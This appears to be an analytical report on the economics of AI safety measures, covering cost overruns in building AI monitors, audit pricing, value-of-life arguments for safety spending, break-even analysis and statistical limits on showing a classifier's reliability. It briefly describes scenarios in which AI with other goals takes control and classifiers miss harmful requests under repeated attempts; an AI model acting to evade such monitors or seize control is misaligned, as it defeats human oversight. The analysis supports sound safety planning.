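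These projects differ from AI monitors in two ways. First, complicated contracts and contractors who joined too late or did poor work together caused 18% of the cost overrun in this category. A developer whose own engineers build the monitor avoids these problems, which reduces the 200% to 164%. Second, the projects were very large, and most monitors presumably cost far less than £40 million.

There is much better evidence on software than the handful of projects behind the 200%. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) collected data on 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and half from companies. The ratio of actual to estimated cost, available for 4,677 of them, had a median of 1.0 and a mean of 1.8, so the typical project came in on budget but the average overrun was 80%. The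 private projects did better, with a median of 0.9 and a mean of 1.4.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between the extreme overruns of small, medium and large projects. The largest overrun was on a small job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

An average overrun of 40% or 80% is far below the Treasury's 200%. Part of the gap may arise because Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured from the final business case, when planners know more than they do at the outline stage used for the Treasury's figures. Their sample also probably makes IT projects look better than they are, because only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to share data and cancelled projects were left out. On the other hand, all of these projects finished before programmers could hand much of their work to AI.

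The evidence supports increasing the estimated cost of building a monitor, but the size of the increase is a matter of judgement. Some data support increases anywhere from about 40% to 200%.

### When a few projects cause most of the overrun

The gap between a median overrun of zero and a mean of 80% comes from a small number of terrible projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that, for projects costing more than twice their estimate, the ratios fit a power law. This means that the probability density of a ratio *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), where a smaller α means more extreme cases. Their best estimate of α was 2.3. If a project has already reached twice its estimate, the chance that it will exceed *x* times the estimate is then

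(*x* / 2)^(−1.3)

About one in eight of these projects exceeds ten times its estimate, and one in 20 exceeds 20 times its estimate. Such overruns would be much rarer under a normal distribution (a bell curve).

A power law may have no finite mean. To calculate the mean, we multiply each ratio by its probability density and integrate out to infinity. The integrand is proportional to *x*^(1−α), so the integral is finite only if α is greater than 2. The variance, which measures how widely the ratios spread around the mean, involves *x*^(2−α) and is finite only if α is greater than 3.

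| α | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | finite | finite |
| Above 2, up to 3 | finite | infinite |
| 2 or below | infinite | undefined |

When α is 2.3 the mean exists, but it is hard to estimate from a sample because the sample average depends so much on the largest project. The expected size of the largest ratio grows with the number of projects to the power 1/(α − 1), or about 0.77, so it would be nearly six times as big on average in a sample ten times as big. The average of a small sample is usually too low because the sample contains no extreme project, but it will be too high if the sample happens to contain one, as may have happened with Mott MacDonald's.

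On the fitted curve, about a ninth of the projects account for about half of the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost. These are the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 11% of those with cost data. (Flyvbjerg and colleagues give 26.5%, which seems to be a share of only the projects that overran.) The group's average ratio on the curve is about 8.7, so it contributes about 0.9 to the overall mean of 1.8.

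For a monitor estimated to cost $10 million, these results imply a median cost of $10 million, a mean of $18 million and a 90th percentile of about $21 million. A developer that adds the average overrun of 80% to its budget will usually have far more money than it needs, but far too little if the project goes badly wrong.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist. They base this on estimates of α that are below 2 only when the tail is taken to start at a ratio between 7.1 and 18.8. This doesn't quite support their conclusion, because whether a mean exists depends on the far end of the tail. Overruns on real projects also have a ceiling, because at some point the company runs out of money or gives up.

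A company can set this ceiling itself by abandoning any project whose spending reaches 2.5 times the estimate, the level at which Mott MacDonald saw clients give up. On the fitted curve, this would reduce the mean ratio from 1.8 to about 1.1. In about 8% of cases, the company would spend 2.5 times the estimate and still have no monitor, so it would also need a plan for running its agents without one.

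An average percentage is more dependable for delays. Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated α at 3.3 for the duration of 962 projects, which is high enough for both the mean and the variance to exist.

They attribute the extreme cases to the parts of an IT system depending on each other, so that trouble in one spreads to the rest. They simulated a system of 300 components. About half had no links to others, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25 and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a random component went over budget by a random amount, and the overrun spread to every component linked to it, directly or indirectly.

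The simulated overruns also fitted a power law, with an α of 2.5. This is limited support, because the fit starts at 28.7 times the estimate in the simulation but at twice the estimate in the real data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also took the largest possible overrun of a component from the real data, and acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on actual projects.

If they are right, a monitor's risk of going far over budget depends more on its links to other systems than on its size. A monitor that must approve every step an agent takes depends on the agent's tools, the servers that run the model and the system that alerts staff. One that reads a copy of the agent's records afterwards has fewer links and is probably less likely to go far over budget, but it can't stop a harmful step in time.

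### Paying for the monitor's computation

The data on IT projects can't be used to correct estimates of what a monitor costs to run, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out operating and maintenance costs. HM Treasury's only generic correction for operating costs is for outsourcing, and it is up to 41%. A developer that rents its computing power could argue that it is buying an IT service and should apply that correction.

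The causes behind the 41% suggest a problem with this. An inadequate business case accounts for 52% of the overrun in outsourcing, and poor information about the project for another 32%. These clients seem to have misjudged what they needed. A developer can easily make that mistake with a monitor, but it can also misjudge the price of computation, probably in the other direction. The yearly bill is

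tokens the monitor reads × cost per token

Token use is likely to exceed the first estimate if agents work for longer and the company connects them to more tools. The cost per token is likely to fall, given the general trend in AI prices and Anthropic's savings on its classifiers.

Suppose the first estimate is $5 million a year, and adding 41% raises it to $7.05 million. If the number of tokens rises by 50% and the cost per token halves, the bill is $3.75 million, so the correction made the estimate worse. If the number of tokens triples and the cost per token halves, the bill is $7.5 million, and the corrected estimate is still too low. For this kind of cost, the 41% is a guess that can easily move the estimate in the wrong direction. A single percentage combines two errors that partly cancel out, so it makes more sense to forecast the number of tokens and the cost per token separately.

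When appraisers have no evidence on operating costs, HM Treasury advises them to ask how far the costs could rise before the project stopped being worthwhile. In the running example, the safeguard's yearly cost could rise by 60%, from $5 million to $8 million, before reaching that point. If the developer is confident that the cost will stay below $8 million, it doesn't need to know the right adjustment.

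### Contracting an audit

The Treasury's outsourcing category is a poor fit for an independent audit, even though the developer pays an outside firm for a service. The category covers services that a client buys continuously for years, such as building maintenance and IT support, while an audit is a single piece of expert work. The evidence of cost overruns in this category also comes from very few projects.

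The type of contract probably matters more than the category. If the auditor charges by the day, the developer pays for any overrun. Under a fixed fee, the developer's bill stays the same, and the auditor either makes less profit or checks less. Checking less makes the audit less informative, and no adjustment to the cost will correct that.

Mott MacDonald's data contain a hint of this. Under the private finance initiative, a contractor takes on much of the risk in return for regular payments. For outsourcing projects of this kind, the payments exceeded the estimate by only 8%, compared with 41% for conventional outsourcing. The comparison is unfair, however, because Mott MacDonald measured the private finance projects from a later stage, when planners had already settled more of the details.

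Unclear scope could still make an audit more expensive than planned. METR estimated that a rigorous investigation of the Hugging Face attack would cost more than 25 times what it had spent on credits for its quick one, so a developer can hardly know the price of an audit before deciding what the auditors should establish. The auditor's quote also won't include the time the developer's own engineers spend answering questions and setting up access.

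Adding 41% to a $500,000 quote gives $705,000. Raising the quote is reasonable if the auditor charges by the day or the scope is vague, but the size of the increase is a guess. A developer that has already bought a few audits would do better to compare its past quotes with the final bills.

### Complying with a rule

The argument is weakest for official estimates of what a rule will cost. These can closely resemble estimates for software projects, since a company might comply by building software, but Harrington and colleagues' evidence contradicts the premise that the estimates are too low. If officials forecast $15 million for a rule that turns out to cost $10 million, adding 41% raises the forecast to about $21 million, more than twice the actual cost.

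British officials could easily make this mistake. The UK government wants appraisers to use the same guide for regulations as for roads, and it describes the adjustment only as an increase in costs. But it also tells them to use the errors in their own past forecasts, and a department whose forecasts were usually too high would have to lower them. If the two instructions conflict, it is better to follow the department's own record. But the evidence comes from other fields, so it doesn't justify a standard reduction for AI rules either.

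A company's internal budget for complying with the same rule is a different estimate, and it may well be too low. Suppose a company tells the government that compliance will cost $1 million, budgets $600,000 for its own engineers to do the work, and spends $750,000. The figure it gave the government was a third too high, but adding 25% to the internal budget would have corrected it.

### Does claimed effectiveness need its own correction?

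The UK government requires appraisers to reduce benefits as well as increase costs, but nobody has a generic percentage for reducing benefits. Mott MacDonald recorded an average shortfall in benefits of only 2%, but the evidence was weak. Some business cases didn't state the expected benefits, and most projects had no later review to show what they had achieved. The researchers relied on interviews and their own judgement for a small number of projects, and Mott MacDonald declined to recommend any figure.

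There is good reason to expect claims about AI safeguards to be too high, because the developer often designs the safeguard, chooses the test and publishes the score, and has an interest in a good result at every stage. Claims can also be too low, because testers may be more skilled than most real attackers, and some attackers may not try if they expect to fail.

Even if the direction of the correction is clear, taking a percentage off the score is a poor way to make it. Suppose two developers report that their classifiers catch 50% and 99.9% of harmful requests. Reducing both scores by a tenth gives 45% and about 90%. The first classifier now misses 55% of harmful requests instead of 50%, while the second misses about 10% instead of 0.1%, about a hundred times as many. If the second developer merely overlooked a few types of attack, this correction is far too harsh.

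Correcting the share of requests each classifier misses is often more sensible. If independent testers usually find three times as many misses as the developer, the second classifier's miss rate goes from 0.1% to 0.3%. The same multiplier can't work for the first classifier, whose miss rate would go from 50% to 150%, so the correction has to depend on how the safeguard fails.

The right correction also depends on what attackers do. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, the classifier's 95% test score must be reduced by 19% to give the share of attackers stopped when each tries five times, and by 92% when each tries 50 times. An average of the two reductions would be wrong for both groups. A developer that has already allowed for repeated attempts should not take off a further percentage for them.

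Claimed effectiveness therefore needs a correction, but the correction should be based on evidence about the particular safeguard and its attackers. Until a developer has that evidence, it can calculate how far the safeguard's benefit could fall short of the claim and still justify the cost. The safeguard in the running example is claimed to prevent 40% of the expected loss and breaks even at 25%, so its benefit could be up to 37.5% smaller than claimed.

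### A $10 million build with a contingency

A contingency is an allowance for risks that remain after the other corrections. The UK government defines it as what is left of the optimism adjustment plus the value of any other unprevented risks. Money spent on prevention belongs in the project's core costs instead.

Suppose a developer's engineers estimate that a new monitor will cost $10 million and take a year. Applying the Treasury's range for software gives a cost of $11 million to $30 million and a duration of about 13 to 18 months. The Treasury tells appraisers to start with the upper figure, so the first corrected estimate is $30 million.

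The developer then takes three steps to reduce the adjustment:

| Step | Cost | Share of the adjustment it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Use its own engineers instead of contractors | none | 18% |
| Agree on full written requirements with every team that will use the monitor | $0.4 million | 18% |
| Test a prototype on real agent records, which deals with half of the risk from technology and innovation | $0.6 million | 17.5% |
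| Total | $1 million | 53.5% |

The remaining adjustment is 46.5% of 200%, or 93%, which comes to $9.3 million. The corrected estimate is now $20.3 million, including the $1 million for prevention.

The return on prevention depends on the size of the starting adjustment. The two steps that cost money remove 35.5% of the adjustment. That saves $7.1 million if the adjustment starts at 200%, and $1.4 million if it starts at 40%, the average overrun for private IT projects. If it starts at 10%, the steps save $355,000, which is less than they cost. An exaggerated starting adjustment can therefore make almost any precaution look worthwhile.

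The developer must also allow for risks that the adjustment doesn't cover. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new monitor will reveal a problem serious enough to make the company pause training for two weeks, as OpenAI did in 2026, and that the pause would cost $50 million in delayed profits. The developer should add the expected cost of $5 million, because the Treasury's percentages come from the cost of building things and don't include delayed profits. But adding a separate sum for trouble connecting the monitor to its agents would count that risk twice, because such trouble is a typical cause of overruns in software projects, which the adjustment already covers.

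| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Engineers' estimate | $10 million |
| Prevention | $1 million |
| Contingency: remaining optimism adjustment | $9.3 million |
| Contingency: possible pause | $5 million |
| Total | $25.3 million |

The contingency is $14.3 million. The UK government generally doesn't give such a sum to the project itself, because it self-insures, covering losses on some projects from its general funds. This works for an organisation with many projects. If it ran 100 projects with the same risk, it could expect about ten pauses at a total cost of $500 million, which 100 allowances of $5 million would cover.

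An AI company with a single monitor can't rely on averages in this way. There is a one-in-ten chance that it will need to pause, and setting aside $5 million would then leave it $45 million short. The $5 million is the right figure for deciding whether the monitor is worth building, if the pause counts as one of the monitor's costs at all. To afford a pause, the company needs access to the full $50 million.

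## How are the benefits put into numbers?

For measures against AI disasters that could kill people, economists usually start from willingness to pay, which is the most people would pay to make a harm less likely. Some multiply it to get a total that society should be ready to spend. Others work backwards from a measure's cost to calculate how effective it would have to be to justify that cost.

### The price of a small cut in risk

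People routinely pay for small cuts in their risk of death. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* notes that airbags add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. Suppose an airbag costs $500 and lowers the owner's chance of dying by 1 in 20,000. If 20,000 people buy one, they spend $10 million and prevent one death among them on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which is the total people will pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. It isn't the price of any particular person's life, and hardly anyone would accept certain death in exchange for that sum.

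Chad Jones, an economist at Stanford who studies growth, applied this figure to AI. As Jones (2025) argues in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a person who values a statistical life at $10 million should be willing to pay

$10 million × 1% = $100,000

to avoid a 1% risk of death. This is more than a year's US economic output (GDP) per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year. The sum counts only people alive today and gives no weight to future generations.

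Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. He estimates that the US gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly in lost output, to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He reasons that if the risk from AI is at least as large, spending at least as much could make sense. US GDP was about $65,000 per person in 2020, so 4% was about $2,600 per person. If the measures had removed the whole risk, that would be less than $900,000 per death avoided. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk is worth less than $9,000, compared with $100,000 in his other comparison. The Covid measures removed only part of the risk, so the true cost per death avoided was higher, but it would reach $10 million only if they removed less than a tenth of the risk.

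Platypus Economics discloses that Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, after writing the work described here.

### How much spending does Jones's model justify?

The $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole 1% risk. No known programme can do that, so Jones built a model in which spending removes part of the risk and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. People choose how much to spend, *x*, to maximise

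satisfaction from what they consume now + (1 − risk after spending *x*) × value of the future

The risk depends on spending like this:

risk after spending = fixed part + removable part × e^(−*k* × spending)

where *k* measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case the risk starts at 1%, and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of that half, so the risk falls to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would bring it down to 0.625%. Jones did not derive these figures from experience with safety research. He chose them as plausible values and varied them.

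Solving the model with the baseline values gives optimal spending of about 16% of GDP. The same method gives almost exactly the 8.3% that Jones reports for a starting risk of 0.5%. He also ran 10 million simulations, each with random values for the starting risk, the removable share, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life ($5 million to $15 million) and the time until the danger arrives (5 to 20 years).

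| Result of Jones's simulations | Baseline | Also valuing a future population of equal size | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for starting risk | 0–2% | 0–2% | 0–10% |
| Average optimal share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations in which the best choice is to spend nothing | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations that justify at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The results vary widely around the average. In a third of the baseline simulations, optimal spending is zero because the risk is too small or the spending does too little to reduce it. Jones shows that optimal spending would also be zero if the starting risk, the share of it that can be removed, or the effectiveness of the spending were five times smaller than in the baseline case.

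Jones's results also look too high for his own assumptions. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 a person at $10 million per life, but it costs a year's GDP per person, which is more than three times as much. Even the first dollars, which achieve the most, return only about 40 cents each. The discrepancy seems to come from the baseline case, which counts the risk reduction from spending a given share of GDP for ten years but the consumption lost in only one. The 16% is correct only if spending works about ten times as well as he says.

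If all ten years of cost are counted, the first dollars spent break even at a starting risk of about 2.5%, and most of the baseline simulations would justify no spending. This also applies to Jones's cautious closing suggestion of $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP.

Some people think the risk is well above 2.5%. Jones cites a survey of experts whose median estimate was 5%, and at that level the first dollars spent would return about $2 each. So he could still be right that the world spends too little, but that conclusion depends much more on the risk figure and on how well spending reduces the risk than his percentages suggest.

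### Would a planner give up the benefits of AI to avoid the risk?

Society can reduce the risks of AI by spending money on safety or by forgoing the technology. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider both options by asking how much extinction risk a benevolent planner deciding for all of humanity would accept for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. In their good scenario, AI does all valuable work, shares human goals, and lets the economy grow about as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20% to 30% a year. In their bad scenarios, AI with other goals takes control and humanity dies out, either at once or later.

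Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a great deal to lower even a small risk, and might prefer not to develop such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. Like Jones, they conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, but their argument depends less on the value of a statistical life and more on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already well off.

Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction as the last, without limit. When γ is 2, the first doubling delivers half the satisfaction that extra consumption could ever add, so even unlimited wealth cannot make up for a large chance of death. Jones found in earlier work that a person with a γ of 1 would accept a 33% risk of extinction in return for 10% yearly growth, but at most a 2% risk with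 a γ of 2 or 3. Growiec and Prettner likewise report that only unlimited satisfaction from wealth can overturn their baseline result, and that the planner would still pay a lot for safety in that case.

Jones calculates that if AI also halved death rates from disease, even someone with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%, because it makes little difference to people whether AI or cancer kills them. A safety measure that delayed such AI would then lead to more deaths from disease as well as costing money, while one that only used computing power or staff time would not cause those deaths unless it slowed development. The case for paying for safety is therefore stronger than the case for halting development.

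The planner's choice also depends on Growiec and Prettner's forecast that AI that outperforms people at every valuable task will irreversibly take over key decisions. Anyone who doubts this forecast would estimate a lower risk, but Growiec and Prettner also leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would raise it.

### The case from ordinary government methods

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the standard cost-benefit test, applied only to people now alive, already supports spending much more on prevention than governments do now. They think a democratic government should not rely on the argument often used for preventing extinction, which appeals to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Many voters don't regard it as a great moral loss if future generations never exist, and the argument would also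 justify extreme sacrifices today for a minuscule reduction in the risk.

Their estimate of the risk starts from figures by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The calculation has four steps:

1. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%.
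2. If the risk is the same in every decade, this is about 1.85% per decade.
3. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion. Each person's risk of dying in one is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%.
4. About 6% of Americans will die of something else within the decade, which brings the average risk for those alive today to about 1%.

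That is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

Jones also uses 1%, but his figure is the risk that AI alone causes extinction. Shulman and Thornley's method gives a little under 0.6% per decade for AI alone. At $10 million per life, removing that risk would be worth nearly $60,000 to each American, or about $20 trillion for the whole country.

Ord's 10% risk for AI also includes outcomes other than mass death. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and permanent rule by machines could do that while leaving billions of people alive. Counting every such catastrophe as 5 billion deaths therefore overstates the number of deaths. Assuming the same risk every decade is another simplification. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away.

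### Can an unmeasured risk justify real spending?

No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can measure the chance of one from past frequency, and surveys are a poor substitute. Shulman and Thornley themselves cite evidence that machine learning researchers gave implausibly different answers in an earlier survey when the wording of a question changed slightly. The 5% in the survey they use covers permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is not directly comparable with the extinction risk in Jones's model.

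Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, since the risk often only has to exceed a low threshold for a precaution to be worthwhile. This is a good answer where the threshold is in fact low. A precaution that costs each American $10 and removes a tenth of the risk from AI would be worth its cost if the risk were 1 in 100,000. The answer is weaker for Jones's much larger programme, which is worthwhile only if the risk is at least about 2.5%, because informed people disagree about whether the risk is that high.

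Another objection is that other spending might save lives more cheaply. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme lowers every American's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that avoids 3,400 expected deaths at about $2.9 million each, which easily passes the $10 million test. But if clinics could save lives for $500,000 each, the same money would save 20,000 people.

A supporter of the programme can give two replies. First, a programme can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money, so a government that can raise enough should fund both the programme and the clinics. Second, the comparison may change with the group of people counted. A catastrophe would threaten all 8 billion people on Earth. Across that whole population, the programme avoids 80,000 expected deaths at $125,000 each, which is cheaper than the clinics. A national health ministry with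 a fixed budget should still choose the clinics, while an international fund might choose the AI programme. Both would need to know how much the programme really lowers the risk, because the figure of 1 in 100,000 is invented.

The main difficulty with the large totals is that even if removing a risk would be worth $20 trillion, a particular monitor, audit or law may not remove any of it. In early 2025, RAND, a US research organisation, asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 types of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes over three rounds of judgements. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that the experts expressed limited optimism. Their answers predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

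Some measures could do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. In Jones's model, spending can be wasted but never increases the risk.

A large total benefit is a reason to look for measures that work. If removing a risk is worth trillions of dollars, it can be sensible to spend billions on research that will probably fail. But Gan's model of computing power, like Jones's model, has to assume how productive safety research is, so a developer can't use either one to decide which research to fund.

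### What must be true for a measure to pay?

Break-even analysis starts from a measure's cost and calculates how effective the measure must be to justify it, so analysts don't have to guess the benefit. In the running example, the required effectiveness is 25%.

RAND applied this logic to AI in an October 2025 report on what must be true before the benefits of different ways to prevent, mitigate and respond to AI risks justify their costs. This appears to be the report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger that Jackson (2026) cites in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Jackson and Frelinger used analogies with cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters to describe AI incidents that would cost from millions to billions of dollars or more, but would still fall well short of a national or global catastrophe.

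The size of the incident greatly changes what a measure has to achieve. Take one that costs $50 million a year:

| Cost of one incident | Incidents the measure must prevent to break even |
|---|---|
| $10 million | five a year |
| $1 billion | one every 20 years |
| $100 billion | one every 2,000 years |

A few years of records could show whether the measure works against incidents in the first row. In the last row, the break-even value is easy to reach because the measure has to succeed only very rarely, but no records will ever show whether it does.

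Jackson expects damaging incidents to become a regular part of AI use. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some failures, which Perrow called "normal accidents", are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. If Jackson is right, much of the benefit of safety measures may come from preventing frequent, medium-sized losses rather than extinction. This would make the benefits easier to estimate, because insurers and companies could count the losses.

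Break-even analysis can also be applied to research. *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), on the discussion site Society Speaks, summarises a study that uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI could be justified under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. RAND apparently summarises the study too.

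The method is easy to illustrate with a programme that costs $10 billion. It could pay for itself in any of three ways:

- **Fewer accidents.** If AI accidents would otherwise cost $20 billion a year for ten years, the programme must prevent 5% of that loss.
- **More use of AI.** If more reliable AI leads companies to adopt it sooner, and AI would otherwise bring $1 trillion in benefits, the programme must increase them by 1%.
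- **Less risk of extinction.** At $10 million for each of 340 million Americans, the programme must lower the risk by about three in a million.

The benefits can be added together, so the programme would also pay for itself if it reached half of the first value and half of the second.

The small size of the third value is a weak reason to fund the programme, because no one can tell whether a research programme lowers the risk of extinction by three in a million, by a thousand times as much or not at all. If such a low threshold were enough, almost any proposal that mentioned extinction would pass. An analyst can make the condition testable by splitting it into parts. For example, the programme would break even if it had a 10% chance of producing a better monitor, developers then had a 10% chance of using the monitor, and using it lowered the risk by three in 10,000. Experts have some experience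 to draw on in judging the two probabilities, and the split at least makes any disagreement about the reduction in risk explicit.

### What is one evaluation worth?

An evaluation's benefit comes from better decisions. Economists call this benefit the value of information and calculate it as the expected cost of acting without the evaluation minus the expected cost of acting with it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it will cause a loss of $10 billion. The developer can remove the danger by delaying the release to repair the model, which costs $200 million. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected cost of 1% × $10 billion = $100 million. That is less than the $200 million cost of delay and repair, so the developer releases it.

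Now the developer can buy a test that has a sensitivity of 80% and wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. If the developer delays every flagged model and releases the rest, the expected cost is

chance of a flag × $200 million + chance of a missed danger × $10 billion

The chance of a flag is (1% × 80%) + (99% × 10%) = 10.7%, so delays cost $21.4 million on average. The chance of a missed danger is 1% × 20% = 0.2%, which adds an average of $20 million. The total is $41.4 million, compared with $100 million without the test, so the test is worth about $59 million before subtracting its price.

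| Sensitivity | Expected cost of delays | Expected loss from missed dangers | Value of the test | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $21.8 million | none | $78 million | 9.2% |
| 80% | $21.4 million | $20 million | $59 million | 7.5% |
| 30% | $20.4 million | $70 million | $10 million | 2.9% |
| 20% | $20.2 million | $80 million | nothing | just under 2% |

The last column shows why the test loses its value. A $200 million delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a $10 billion loss is above 2%. With a sensitivity of 80%, a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 1% to 7.5%, so the developer should delay. With a sensitivity of 20%, a flag raises that chance to slightly below 2%, so the developer should release the model whatever the result. The test has value only if its sensitivity is above 20.2%.

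In this example, each percentage point of sensitivity adds about $1 million to the value of the test, and each percentage point of false alarms subtracts about $2 million. An evaluator that makes a test stricter should therefore check that it gains at least two points of sensitivity for each extra point of false alarms.

At 80% sensitivity, even a test that cost $10 million, as much as the investigation METR described, would be worth much more than it cost, but at 30% it would be worth slightly less than it cost.

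The value also depends on how worried the developer was to begin with. With the same test (80% sensitivity, 10% false alarms), the results are:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | release | nothing |
| 1% | release | $59 million |
| 2% | either | $137 million |
| 5% | delay | $73 million |
| 10% | delay | nothing |

If a model has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous before testing, it is probably safe enough to release even if the test flags it. If that chance is 10%, a model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should delay release whatever the result. The test is worth most between these two values, where the developer doesn't know whether to release the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute wants governments to make reducing uncertainty one of their main policy goals. The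 table gives some support for this, as long as the new information could change somebody's decision.

### When a test does harm or helps only other people

A developer rarely knows a test's sensitivity, because measuring it would require a supply of truly dangerous models. A developer that believes the sensitivity is 80% when it is really 20% risks more by trusting a clean result than by delaying flagged models. Delaying them raises the expected cost only from $100 million to $100.2 million, plus the price of the test.

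Suppose the developer could also buy a $20 million safeguard that halves the expected loss from a released model. Without a test, it would buy the safeguard and face an expected cost of $70 million, made up of $20 million for the safeguard and $50 million in expected losses. With a test that it believes catches 80% of dangerous models, it would reasonably skip the safeguard for any model that passes. If the test really catches only 20%, the expected cost rises to $100.2 million, about $30 million more than without the test, even though the test gives correct results for nearly nine models in ten.

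These calculations also count the whole $10 billion loss, whoever suffers it. A developer that expects to pay only $1 billion of it, through lawsuits and lost business, would find a delay worthwhile only if the model had more than a 20% chance of being dangerous. A flagged model has a 7.5% chance, so this developer would release it anyway. The test would therefore be worth nothing to the developer, although it would be worth $59 million to society if the developer acted on the result.

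Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research. The tax could also pay for tests. But if the developer would release a flagged model anyway, a free test prevents no loss unless someone else can make the developer wait or the developer has to bear more of the $10 billion itself.

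## What can testing show about a safeguard's reliability?

Suppose a developer sends its classifier 3,000 harmful requests and the classifier blocks them all. The true failure rate is probably still above zero. A classifier that lets through one harmful request in 10,000 would pass this test about three times out of four. The developer can use a clean result only to rule out high failure rates.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

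If the classifier misses a share *p* of harmful requests and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the failure rate at which a clean run becomes unlikely, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of such test runs would show no failures, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that a trial did not detect, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains.

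So 3,000 clean tests support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, and a claim of one in a million takes about three million. A failure doesn't make the test useless, but it raises the number required:

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

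The last two columns apply only if the developer leaves the classifier unchanged. If the developer repairs it after a failure, the result is a new classifier, and the count has to start again.

The reliability a developer needs to show depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 capable attackers each make one attempt a year, and any success would be a disaster. To keep the yearly chance of disaster below 1%, the classifier must miss fewer than one attempt in 100,000. Showing this takes 300,000 tests without a miss. Automated tests at one cent each would cost $3,000 in total. If an expert paid $150 an hour spent ten minutes on each test, the total would be $7.5 million.

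Automatically generated tests often provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. A program can easily turn 300 attacks into 3,000 by rewording each one ten times. If all ten wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the developer effectively has 300 independent tests and can only claim a failure rate of one in 100.

Poor scoring has a similar effect. If an automated grader overlooks some of the harmful answers, the bound becomes

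3 ÷ (*n* × share of failures that the test would reveal)

If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound that clean tests place on the failure rate doubles. If it misses every failure of a particular kind, no number of clean tests can show how often that kind occurs.

Evaluators may also run out of time. SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, but a short deadline would limit tests of a safeguard in the same way. An evaluator that could run 3,000 tests in 20 days would complete 600 in four. If the safeguard passed all 600, the result would support a claim of at most one failure in 200, whereas 3,000 passes would support a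 claim of at most one in 1,000.

### A million years of testing

Testing a system for long enough to show that it almost never fails can be impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean an average wait of about 114 years for the first failure, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

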